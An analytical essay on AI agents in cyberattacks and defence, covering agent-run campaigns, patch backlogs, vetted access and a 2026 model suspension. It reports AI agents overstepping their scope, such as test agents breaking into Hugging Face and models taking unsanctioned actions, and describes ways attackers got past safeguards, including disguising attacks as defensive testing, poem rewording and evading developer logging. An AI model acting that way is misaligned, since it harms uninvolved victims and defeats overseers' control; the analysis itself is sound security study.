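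The clearest evidence of scale came the following summer. GreyNoise's *AI-Orchestrated Campaign Against PaperCut NG/MF* reconstructs an attack on PaperCut, a program organizations use to manage their printers. On August 27, 2026, PaperCut published an advisory about two flaws. Four days later, an attacker who probably spoke Russian started with an empty folder and took control of a stranger's server in just under four hours. The attacker used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents.

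The next morning, hundreds of agents began working through a list of targets. They got into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. In the end they compromised at least 440 systems at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the systems belonged to schools and other educational bodies, probably because many of PaperCut's customers are in education.

The agents also adapted after getting in. On some networks they took passwords from the server's memory, on others they used an older, unpatched flaw, and where PaperCut already ran with an administrator's rights, they gave themselves a new account. A script could have included all three routes, but someone would have had to write them first. During the campaign, the agents also found and fixed a bug in their own software.

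The attack was much less impressive in depth, with the attacker gaining full control of the Windows network at only 12 organizations. This took seven minutes at one American high school, so the number may be small partly because the attacker did not follow up on every victim at once. GreyNoise attributes delays of several days at some victims to the attacker's inaction. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* reports that a second security company, Blackpoint, observed the campaign separately, which makes this case better supported than most.

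An attacker does not need much skill to run agents this way. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that OALABS researchers recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server the attacker had used. The attacker often typed only vague requests, and Claude worked out which services to examine, wrote the exploit code and collected the passwords. The agents raised both N and v, because someone who might not have managed one intrusion carried out 14.

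In April, a Google vice president said that mass attacks run entirely by agents had not yet been widely observed (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). In November, Google described what it believed was the first cyberattack with no person involved at any stage. The hackers' system, which Google named exploit_agent, watched for new patches, worked out which flaw each one repaired, and wrote and launched an exploit (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

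Google's claim is weaker than the headline of NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* suggests. Investigators found the system on an exposed server, together with data stolen from victims. But the article notes that Google did not say how many organizations were affected or explicitly establish that an exploit written by the system led to the theft. A person could have stolen the data by other means. People set the goals for the PaperCut and online-shop campaigns, but those campaigns are better evidence of what agents did to real victims.

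### Simulated networks

Researchers studying real attacks usually cannot count failures or repeat an attack. AISI can do both on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. A newer version of the model finished in six of ten, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts.

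With only ten attempts each, part of the rise from three completions to six could be luck. A small improvement per step would also explain it. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need about 96% reliability at each step to finish three times in ten, and about 98% to finish six in ten.

Retrying helps an attacker a great deal if nobody notices. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 97%. Irregular reports a similar pattern in one of its tests of long attack scenarios, where GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% but solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol's average success rate was 27%.

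AISI's networks allow this kind of persistence because nobody is defending them. The attacker starts inside, no security software interferes, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Nobody was watching Zero Energy either. According to Help Net Security, AISI acknowledged that The Last Ones was an easier target than most real networks.

Adding the missing defenders could change the result considerably. Suppose, to invent a figure, that half of all failed attempts alerted someone who then permanently shut the attacker out. An attacker with a 30% success rate per attempt would get in about 46% of the time, even with unlimited attempts. But this helps only organizations with someone to respond to alerts, and a company with 50 employees may have nobody. For such companies, AISI's undefended networks may be fairly realistic.

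### Agents that exceed their scope

A Metasploit exploit attacks the address its user enters. If it hits the wrong company, the user typed the wrong address or did not have permission. Worms have spread further than their authors wanted, but they did so by repeating a programmed action. An AI agent can select a different target on its own because attacking it seems useful for the agent's task.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI then required isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and tools, and broader monitoring for work on models that can hack. OpenAI said its Astra model was not involved in the break-in.

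AISI had a smaller incident while testing GPT-5.6 Sol. It told the agents which networks they could attack and listed several systems that were off limits. It also gave them internet access to download tools, without saying exactly how they could use that access. According to OpenAI, the model took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. AISI thinks its instructions may have contributed to these actions, so a more careful tester might have prevented them.

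Criminals have the same problem. The PaperCut attacker tried to avoid 28 countries, including Russia and China, but GreyNoise's table of victims lists 20 systems in eight of those countries, including nine in South Africa. GreyNoise treats this as agents deviating from their instructions but does not know why it happened. A mistake in the downloaded country database that the attacker used to sort addresses could also explain it.

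OpenAI's own measurements suggest that developers can reduce the problem. International Business Times reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of test runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. OpenAI ran these tests without the safety instructions it gives the models in actual use. At the older model's rate, a security team that set hundreds of agents on its own network should have expected some of them to attack something they were not supposed to.

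There are reasons to doubt that the problem is nearly solved. The rate had risen before, as GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks, although OpenAI described the absolute rates as low. Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that AISI still saw Astra, the model behind GPT-6 Cyber, pursue targets outside its scope in a minority of simulated cases, even when the task explicitly stated the scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

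An honest tester running AI agents could break into a stranger's systems by accident. The argument for releasing tools did not have to account for this risk, since Farmer and Venema could assume that an honest administrator running SATAN would cause little trouble. Because defenders can also make this mistake, giving a model only to them reduces the risk but does not remove it.

### Noise, defending agents and the people who collect the money

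Automated attacks are noisy. Google says the systems it found leave behind recognizable traffic and code that defenders can detect. Basic defenses also still work. In the PaperCut campaign, a web firewall run by Cloudflare stopped an attempt on at least one target. But the noise helps only organizations that monitor for it, and Google expects the attackers' systems to become stealthier.

Researchers have learned about several of these attacks through the attackers' carelessness. Fagerland found the online-shop campaign because the hacker had left the software that managed the agents open to the internet. The DFIR Report, Google and Blackpoint also learned much of what they know from files on exposed servers. More careful attackers are less likely to appear in such reports, so the known cases probably make agent-run attacks look clumsier than they are, and may make them look more common among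 amateurs.

Defenders can run agents too, at the same low prices as attackers. Any of the 1,200 shops could have ordered the same attack on itself for about $4 per attempt. AISI reports that when it tried something similar with several models on a copy of its own systems, every model found problems worth fixing. This is a strong argument for giving defenders access, since cost was one reason small companies went without testing.

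Irregular counters that an attacker needs only one weak point, while the defender has to cover them all. Defenders also have to act on what the agents find and investigate the alerts that attackers trigger. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, patched two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work and were probably written by AI, but TechRadar notes that defenders had to spend time checking them. A shop with no security staff would gain little from a $4 test unless somebody else, such as its web host, fixed the flaws.

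Zhuo and colleagues agree that defenders need agents that can attack, but do not conclude that developers should release such agents to everyone. They want offensive agents to run only on audited test networks, with the lessons passed on to agents that can only defend. This would preserve much of the benefit of testing, although a simulated network may not contain the particular mistakes a real shop has made.

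The best reason to expect harm to grow more slowly than the number of break-ins is that people still choose the targets and collect the money. The React2Shell operator pursued only some break-ins and checked the stolen data, and the PaperCut attacker did not follow up every break-in immediately. If one person can deal properly with 20 victims a year, going from 20 break-ins to 400 lets that person pick better victims but does not multiply the harm by 20.

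This limit depends on the crime. Negotiating a ransom takes time for each victim, while stolen card numbers can be sold in bulk. In September, the Israeli security company Gambit documented agent-driven break-ins at 25 companies that yielded at least 600,000 credit card records. More attempts will therefore probably increase card theft before they increase ransomware by a similar amount. Agents may also take over some of the work that follows a break-in, as Claude did when it sorted stolen files for GTG-1002.

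## Patches and detection signatures, and what they can do against a model

Defenders can lower an attack's chance of success, s in the formula for yearly harm, in two main ways. Software makers patch the flaw it relies on, and security companies write signatures that recognize the attacker's tool. Both work well against a published tool because it stays the same while defenders study it.

### How defenders wear down a tool

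A Metasploit exploit becomes less useful as more computers are patched against the flaw it targets. For example, the exploit for the Windows file-sharing flaw that WannaCry used fails on every computer with Microsoft's March 2017 patch, no matter how skilled the person running it is.

Cobalt Strike is harder to defend against because it mostly does not depend on a flaw. An intruder who is already inside a network installs its remote-control program, Beacon, and sends it commands. Microsoft has nothing to patch, so defenders have to recognize Beacon instead. They can because Cobalt Strike is one product with numbered versions. A security company obtains a copy, finds byte sequences that appear in every Beacon made with that version, and sends its customers a signature that matches them.

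Google published 165 detection rules for Cobalt Strike in November 2022. Its researchers had collected 34 versions of the product and noticed that the cracked copies criminals used were usually at least one version behind the one on sale. They wrote rules only for the older versions, so that the rules would catch criminals and mostly spare paying testers.

In March 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC to disrupt the servers and web domains that criminals ran with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Fortra owns Cobalt Strike, and hospitals share security information through Health-ISAC. Two years later Fortra reported that the number of unauthorized copies it saw in use had fallen by 80%. It also said that malicious servers now stayed up for an average of less than a week after detection in the US, and less than two weeks worldwide.

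Fortra was measuring misuse of its own product, and its figure doesn't show how much of the drop came from signatures, takedowns or attackers changing tools. By 2022 some attackers had moved to Sliver, a free program with similar functions, so intrusions probably fell by much less than 80%. Many criminals still had to give up a tool they knew, but this took a long time. In 2020, eight years after Cobalt Strike's release, it was still among the most common tools on the malicious servers that Recorded Future counted.

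### What "no patch" means for a model

Developers can patch the flaws a model finds, although nobody can patch its ability to hack. OpenBSD's repair of its 27-year-old flaw works against Mythos Preview, every other model and human attackers.

Once everyone has patched a flaw, an exploit for it is useless, but a model can look for another flaw in the same program or a different one. A developer can withdraw access to a model that it hosts, but this does not fix the software that the model was attacking.

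Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, as the hackers' exploit_agent system did. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's researchers expect that within a few years even less capable models may be able to write exploits for disclosed flaws. A patch would then still protect everyone who installs it, but it would expose everyone else sooner than before.

Hacking models attack software, which can be patched, so Shevlane and Dafoe's doubt that anyone could patch the harm from AI misuse does not apply to them. Defense against these models depends on whether maintainers can fix flaws, and users can install the fixes, as fast as models find new ones.

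### What signatures can still match

A signature for Beacon works because many criminals run nearly the same program. An agent can write a new exploit or a new remote-control program for each target, so bytes taken from one victim's computer may match nothing on the next. Google's method of sparing the newest version does not carry over either, because a version number can't distinguish a criminal from a tester who uses the same model.

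A signature that describes the flaw still works. Any exploit of the OpenBSD flaw, for example, has to send the kind of implausible report that the signature detects. Defenders used the same principle for the two PHP flaws announced on October 21, since any exploit code attackers generated afterwards had to go through one of them. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes while companies such as Wiz and Cloudflare helped prepare protections in advance.

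A defender has to know the flaw to write such a signature. If only the attacker knows it, defenders have to look for suspicious behavior instead. For example, a program that reads the memory where Windows keeps passwords looks suspicious whether it is Mimikatz or a tool an AI agent wrote an hour ago.

New attack techniques make detection harder. In a sample of 166 of the Linux exploits, OpenAI's agents used ten techniques that were new to both its researchers and outside kernel experts. OpenAI has not published the details, which keeps the techniques from criminals but also means that most defenders cannot look for them yet.

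However, attackers' agents do not always write their own code. Claude mostly ran public tools for the espionage group GTG-1002, and signatures for those tools are still useful. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the code in agent-run attacks is new, but Litvak's method of searching malware for known open-source components could provide one.

Attackers can also target the programs that apply signatures. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of flaws its models have found in open-source software lists high-severity ones in Suricata, which inspects network traffic, and ClamAV, which scans files for malware.

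### From finding to fixing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, partly because it had found most of them only weeks before.

A finding passes through several stages before it protects anyone. The model produces a candidate, which is a crash or a suspected flaw. One of six outside security firms reproduces it and judges how serious it is. Anthropic or the firm then reports it to the program's maintainers. They write and release a patch, which users then install. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

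The May figures in the table come from Anthropic's first update on Project Glasswing and from a message on Openwall (2026), a site for open-source security, that quoted the dashboard.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

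The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number waiting for one tripled. Over those five months, maintainers received about 21 reports a day from Anthropic and patched about three. The gap may be slightly larger, because Anthropic removed duplicate reports from the November total (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the small number of patches:

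- Most reports were still within the 90 days that its policy gives maintainers.
- Some maintainers patch a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss the repair.
- Maintainers already had more work than they could handle.

The first reason no longer applies to the reports Anthropic had sent by May. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have been open in November, apart from any that Anthropic has since removed as duplicates. Unannounced patches could account for some of these, but the dashboard's figures suggest that overload explains much of the backlog.

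By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 flaws rated high or critical (14%), but 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). They seem to fix the more dangerous flaws first, which is encouraging, although Anthropic may also have reported those earlier.

Critics have measured progress against all findings, which gives lower rates. About five months into the project, VulnCheck calculated that only 0.8% of findings had been fixed and 9.8% had reached a maintainer. On the same basis, the November figures are 1.7% and 13%. The total includes thousands of candidates that no person has examined, but the measure is still reasonable. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed, so many of the rest are probably real, though perhaps less serious, because the firms review the most serious ones first.

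Bruce Schneier, a security researcher who co-wrote one of the 2017 studies of rediscovery, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* on his blog, Schneier on Security, that there was "something fishy" about the data and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. Anthropic's answer is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding before it releases the details. Outsiders can later check that the description has not changed, but they cannot judge how serious a flaw is until the details are released.

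Anthropic points out that a patch on the dashboard may not be installed anywhere. Kenna and Cyentia found that organizations took about 900 days to fix half of the flaws in their Linux and SAP software. Many of the projects on Anthropic's list are also components inside other products, whose makers have to pass the patch on.

### Who has to do the fixing

A vendor can fix many flaws quickly. Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview and shipped all the fixes in its April release. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* puts that at more than 20 times Mozilla's monthly average. Mozilla employs engineers who know the code, decides for itself when to release, and can update most users' browsers automatically.

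Businesses also patch their own code quickly. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool for scanning and repairing code, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source projects usually depend on volunteers.

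Some of those volunteers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average leaves out the slowest cases if it covers only flaws that already had patches. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to seeking agreement on a manageable pace before it sends a project large numbers of findings. This is considerate to maintainers, but it leaves known flaws unpatched for longer, and the agreed pace doesn't limit attackers who have a similar model.

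A model can also write patches for the flaws it finds, but someone still has to check that each patch removes the flaw and breaks nothing else. OpenAI's agents drafted a patch for each of the 948 Linux flaws. The company had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with candidate patches by the time it launched GPT-6 Cyber, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). These patches are proposals for the maintainers to evaluate, as Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) notes.

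Whether draft patches let maintainers keep up with reports depends on how much time the patches save. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a volunteer receives six reports a week and can handle five. The backlog grows by 52 a year. If draft patches let the volunteer handle eight a week, the backlog shrinks by two a week until a newer model leads to more reports. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes another way to save maintainers time, a program run with the security company Trail of Bits in which engineers review findings before the maintainers see them.

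One hopeful sign comes from Linux, whose creator, Linus Torvalds, wrote in his November 8 kernel update that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true" (ITPro). This is only his impression from one week, and Linux has far more developers than most of the 680 projects on Anthropic's list.

Large companies can be slow too. Brian Martin, who has spent years cataloguing vulnerabilities, argues in jericho.blog's *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About* (2026) that Microsoft's security response team was a bottleneck before Mythos existed. He points to BlueHammer, an exploit whose author was frustrated with how the team works and published it without coordinating with Microsoft. If more reports mean longer waits, more researchers may do the same, and attackers would get exploits before there are patches.

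### How quickly attackers exploit a new flaw

Much of the alarm about slow patching is based on statistics showing attackers exploiting new flaws ever faster. In an April paper on Mythos, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, wrote that "time to exploitation has been reduced to minutes". Martin thinks the claim almost certainly came from the Zeroday Clock, a website that tracks these times, and he had already criticized the site's method as seriously flawed.

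Statistics on how quickly attackers exploit disclosed flaws are easy to get wrong. Suppose attackers exploit half of the flaws they ever use ten days after disclosure and the other half after two years. The average is about a year for flaws disclosed in 2022 but ten days for flaws disclosed last month, because nobody has yet exploited the slow half. The average therefore appears to fall even though attackers are no faster.

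Counts of exploited flaws also depend on how thoroughly exploitation is recorded. VulnDB, a commercial database, listed 4,123 exploited flaws at the start of 2025 and 7,014 in April 2026, but Martin says that much of the increase came from an effort to catalogue exploitation, including old cases. Better record-keeping might also partly explain Google's finding that exploited flaws rose along with disclosures in 2026.

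Martin is still not optimistic. He thinks the main bottleneck is what happens after disclosure. The US government's National Vulnerability Database adds the severity scores and product names that scanning software needs to identify an organization's affected machines. In April it had more than 32,000 flaws awaiting analysis and had set aside another 94,000 that it will probably never analyze. Martin expects that even a 25% rise in disclosures because of Mythos would do organizations as much harm as good. He gives no calculation, but Google's count of monthly disclosures more than doubled between January and August, well past his threshold.

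Some well-documented attacks have also come quickly, such as the PaperCut campaign, which began four days after the company's advisory. Elze, who calls much of the Mythos coverage hype, agrees that the time between disclosure and attack has been shrinking for years and that models will shorten it further. A few fast cases cannot show what is typical, but even without a precise average, defenders can know that waiting has become riskier.

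Faster exploit writing does the most damage to organizations that used to patch in time. A company that installs patches after ten days is safe from an exploit that takes a month to write but exposed to one that takes an hour, while a company that takes 900 days is exposed to both. If exploit times fall to hours, careful organizations will lose some of their advantage over careless ones, unless they can install patches nearly as fast or have other protections.

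### Whether the supply of flaws can run out

The optimistic view is that each repair is permanent. Schneier points out in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security) that no attacker can ever again use the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, says defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", which Anthropic quotes in its marketing.

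Since programmers also keep adding flaws, the supply will settle where repairs balance additions. Suppose a program gains 100 exploitable flaws a year. If defenders remove 20% of the existing flaws each year, the number settles at 500, because 20% of 500 is 100. If they remove 80% a year, it settles at 125. If they also run the model on new code before release and catch 80 of the 100 new flaws, only 20 new flaws a year get through, and the number settles at 25. This makes checking before release very valuable. Users would also not have to install patches for the flaws caught this way. Schneier expects such checks to become a normal part of development.

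So far, the supply of flaws shows no sign of running out. GPT-6 Cyber found many serious flaws in Firefox after Mozilla's 271 repairs, and in Linux after three months of repairs. But it was stronger than the models that had searched before, so these results mainly show that the earlier models had missed a lot. Searching with the same model before and after the repairs would better test whether the supply is shrinking.

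How easily a flaw can be patched also depends on the kind of system. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay by Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, separates systems that are easy to patch, such as phones, browsers and major internet services, from those that are hard or impossible to patch, such as industrial equipment, cars, fridges and electrical transformers. Large cloud systems are a further problem because they have thousands of interacting services, which makes it hard to tell whether a suspected flaw is real.

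Schneier and Raghavan think the defense will win "eventually, probably", after what may be a few years of constant hacks. They recommend putting a strict, constantly updated firewall between the internet and any equipment that nobody can patch. This would keep out an attacker who knows of a flaw in the equipment, provided that the firewall has no exploitable flaw of its own and that the owner sets it up, which the owner of a fridge, for example, may not know to do.

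### Changing the design

Elze argues that defenders ended earlier waves of attacks mainly by changing the design of the technology until the attacks were no longer worthwhile, rather than by patching faster. In the 1990s, computers often ran many network services that anyone could reach, until firewalls that were on by default blocked access to most of them. Exploit kits such as Blackhole depended heavily on browser plug-ins like Java and Flash, which browser makers eventually removed. Criminals used to copy card numbers from the memory of shop tills, until chip cards and encryption between the card reader and the payment company made the numbers much less useful.

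Each change ended one method of attack, but the crime continued. Attackers who could no longer exploit plug-ins turned to macros in office documents, shortcut files and the administration tools that come with Windows. Against models, though, changes of this kind have an advantage over patches. A patch removes one flaw, and a model can then search for another. Removing plug-ins eliminated every flaw in them, including those nobody had found.

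The closest equivalent today may be programming languages that prevent memory errors, which Elze expects to spread where the risk justifies the cost. Most of the flaws with public identifiers on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, such as writing beyond the end of a buffer. A program written entirely in such a language would have very few of them for a model to find. It could still contain logic errors, like the one on the dashboard that let anyone become an administrator of the chat program Rocket.Chat.

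Isolation is another design change, though a weaker one. OpenAI recommends running programs inside Firecracker or gVisor, which confine an attacker who has taken over one program. Anthropic's dashboard lists a high-severity flaw in Firecracker. Help Net Security reports that in OpenAI's controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined several flaws to break out of isolated environments. Isolation forces attackers to find more flaws, which was a bigger obstacle when each one took an expert weeks to find.

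OpenAI also measured how much hardening raises the cost of an attack by running its pipeline on an adapted version of Google's kernelCTF, a hardened Linux kernel that exposes less code to ordinary users. The agents produced 21 exploits giving full control for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. That is less than a quarter more than the $1,279 each on the ordinary desktop system. The hardened kernel probably contains fewer usable flaws in total, but OpenAI spent too little on that run to show how many.

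Redesign is slow because people depend on the old technology. The Blackhole exploit kit began spreading in 2010, and Adobe did not retire Flash until the end of 2020. Models that write code could make it easier to move old programs to safer languages, but maintainers who already have thousands of reported flaws to fix would have to check the new code as carefully as any other.

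## What developers can control after release

A hosted AI model runs on its developer's servers, and customers reach it through accounts. The developer can therefore see what customers ask for, refuse some requests, reserve some abilities for people it has vetted, and close accounts. This control let Anthropic switch off Mythos 5, a hosted model, for every customer in one evening in June 2026. The publisher of a tool like Mimikatz can do none of this once other people have copies. Even a court order did not let Cobalt Strike's owner take back every cracked copy.

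### Refusals

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes two ways developers make a model refuse harmful requests. They train the model to decline them, and they run filters, separate programs that check each request and answer.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives separate figures for the effects of filters and refusal training. OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining exploits together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual filters and only 2.0% without them, because its training still made it decline. OpenAI removes these filters for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less often, completed 95.0%.

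A test like this mostly shows how a model treats people who ask openly. The espionage group GTG-1002 got Claude's help by disguising its attack as defensive testing. Rescorla calls refusals "modestly effective" for hosted models, but notes that some ways around them are surprisingly simple, such as rewriting the request as a poem. He expects researchers to keep finding new ones.

Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) that neither it nor any other developer it knew of had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release of such a model. A week later it released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with filters that passed risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Within three days, Amazon researchers had found a way around the filters.

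A developer that learns of a bypass can change the filter once for all users, so distributing the fix takes almost no effort. By contrast, when Rapid7 changes Metasploit, criminals can keep using the old version.

### The record that attackers leave

According to Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, attackers who used a leading hosted model needed fake accounts, which the developer kept trying to close, and had to phrase requests so that the model would help. The developer still logged everything, so if it later noticed the attack, defenders could learn the attacker's methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk helped limit attackers' use of AI agents until mid-2026. By comparison, the makers of Metasploit do not see whom its users attack.

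The known cases partly support him. Anthropic could describe GTG-1002's campaign in detail because it had the record of Claude's work. But the low-skilled attacker who broke into 14 companies used Claude and Codex anyway, and researchers recovered those sessions from the attacker's own server. Logging therefore deters attackers who think about being caught, and it may help identify the others only after they have done damage. Attackers can also avoid this logging by running their agents on other people's poorly protected AI services, as in the case Symantec studied, which leaves the record with a victim who may never look at it.

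### Vetted access in December 2026

Vetted access means giving an ability only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Anthropic's Project Glasswing started this way in April and added about 150 organizations in June. On October 6, Anthropic merged it into a broader Cyber Verification Program with three levels. OpenAI's Daybreak program has two levels.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply |
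|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | The above, plus authorized break-in tests and exploit writing | Organizations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | The above, plus authorized tests of systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users |
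| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive work with general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol | Organizations and individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Exploit work and security tests with models trained for them | Organizations and individuals |

Glasswing's members moved to Specialized Access, for which Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5 to a small group of approved Red customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to include all Red customers over the following weeks and was also letting more Blue users test Astra. Google's similar program, Fairwind, offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on hacking.

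Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the checks applicants must pass. Individuals show a passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Red Team Access also need evidence that they do red team work, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published flaw, and they must carry out background checks. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It bans some uses at every access level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

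Criminals have the same reason to steal a vetted account as they had to steal Cobalt Strike licenses, and many of the access terms concern this risk. Anthropic requires customers to replace the access keys their software uses to reach the model at least every seven days, and from December 15 it will no longer accept long-lived keys even for Defense Access. OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys since September. A stolen access key stops working when it expires or the developer cancels it, whereas a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike can work for years.

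These measures do little to stop an approved tester who decides to attack a stranger. Against such testers, Anthropic relies on monitoring and on its right to withdraw access at any time from anyone who breaks its rules.

### How much the levels restrict

Anthropic tested the levels on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out attacks in several stages. Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten challenges under each set of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results:

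- Without vetted access, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt.
- Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four.
- Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

The last result, 68%, is almost the same as the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports for the model with no safeguards. The filters still block Red Team users from deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems. But for ordinary break-ins, protection at this level depends on whom Anthropic admits and what it detects afterwards.

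The Defense Access result shows why refusals and monitoring work better together. If each attempt had an 8% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. Refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker, but the ten attempts would leave about nine blocked attacks in the log of an account that Anthropic can link to a real person or company.

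### Sharing results without sharing the model

Since August, some customers have been able to use Mythos 5 without giving it instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Claude Security runs the model on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but the customer cannot ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic is also helping security companies build the model into their products on similar terms, and does not yet approve products whose customers can prompt the model directly.

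Publishers of attack tools could not separate defensive from offensive use in this way. Anyone who had SATAN could scan a stranger's network as easily as their own. The separation is incomplete for Claude Security too, because a list of flaws in a widely used open-source program also helps anyone who wants to attack its other users. Anthropic says the service is for code that customers own. An attacker who got around that rule would still need another way to write the exploits.

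### The suspension of June 2026

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order that cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed letter", a notice that a particular company needs a license for particular exports. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The law firm called it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

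The government cited national security, but Anthropic found no specific explanation in the letter it received. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The trigger was the Amazon researchers' bypass. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that they prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. These details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the bypass look minor. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that Amazon alerted senior White House officials, and that the government's recent clash with Anthropic over military use of Claude led some people to suspect a political motive.

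On June 26 the government let a limited group use Mythos 5 again, which Anti-Abuse puts at about 100 US companies and federal agencies that protect critical infrastructure. On June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that Anthropic had added one filter aimed at the Amazon technique, and that the Commerce Department's AI testing center had reviewed the safeguards. Anthropic says the filter stops the technique in more than 99% of attempts, but that figure does not measure how well the safeguards resist other techniques.

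The suspension lasted 18 days. The publisher of a tool could not have carried out such an order, let alone reversed it. But the order was crude, since customers who had done nothing wrong lost access to the models overnight because of what a few researchers had shown. Anthropic now checks the identity of people in its vetted program, so it could probably suspend access more selectively next time, at least among those users.

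Switching off a model does not undo what people have already gained from it, so anyone who had found a flaw with Fable 5 still knew about it. A rival developer can also train its own model on a hosted model's answers, which is called distillation. Rescorla cites Anthropic's claim that the Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with more than three million exchanges. He thinks developers probably can't block all such traffic because it is a tiny share of the total.

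### Models that anyone can download

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model. The developer cannot log its use, close an account or, as Rescorla puts it, "unrelease" it. Versions with the safeguards removed are already widely available and lose little ability.

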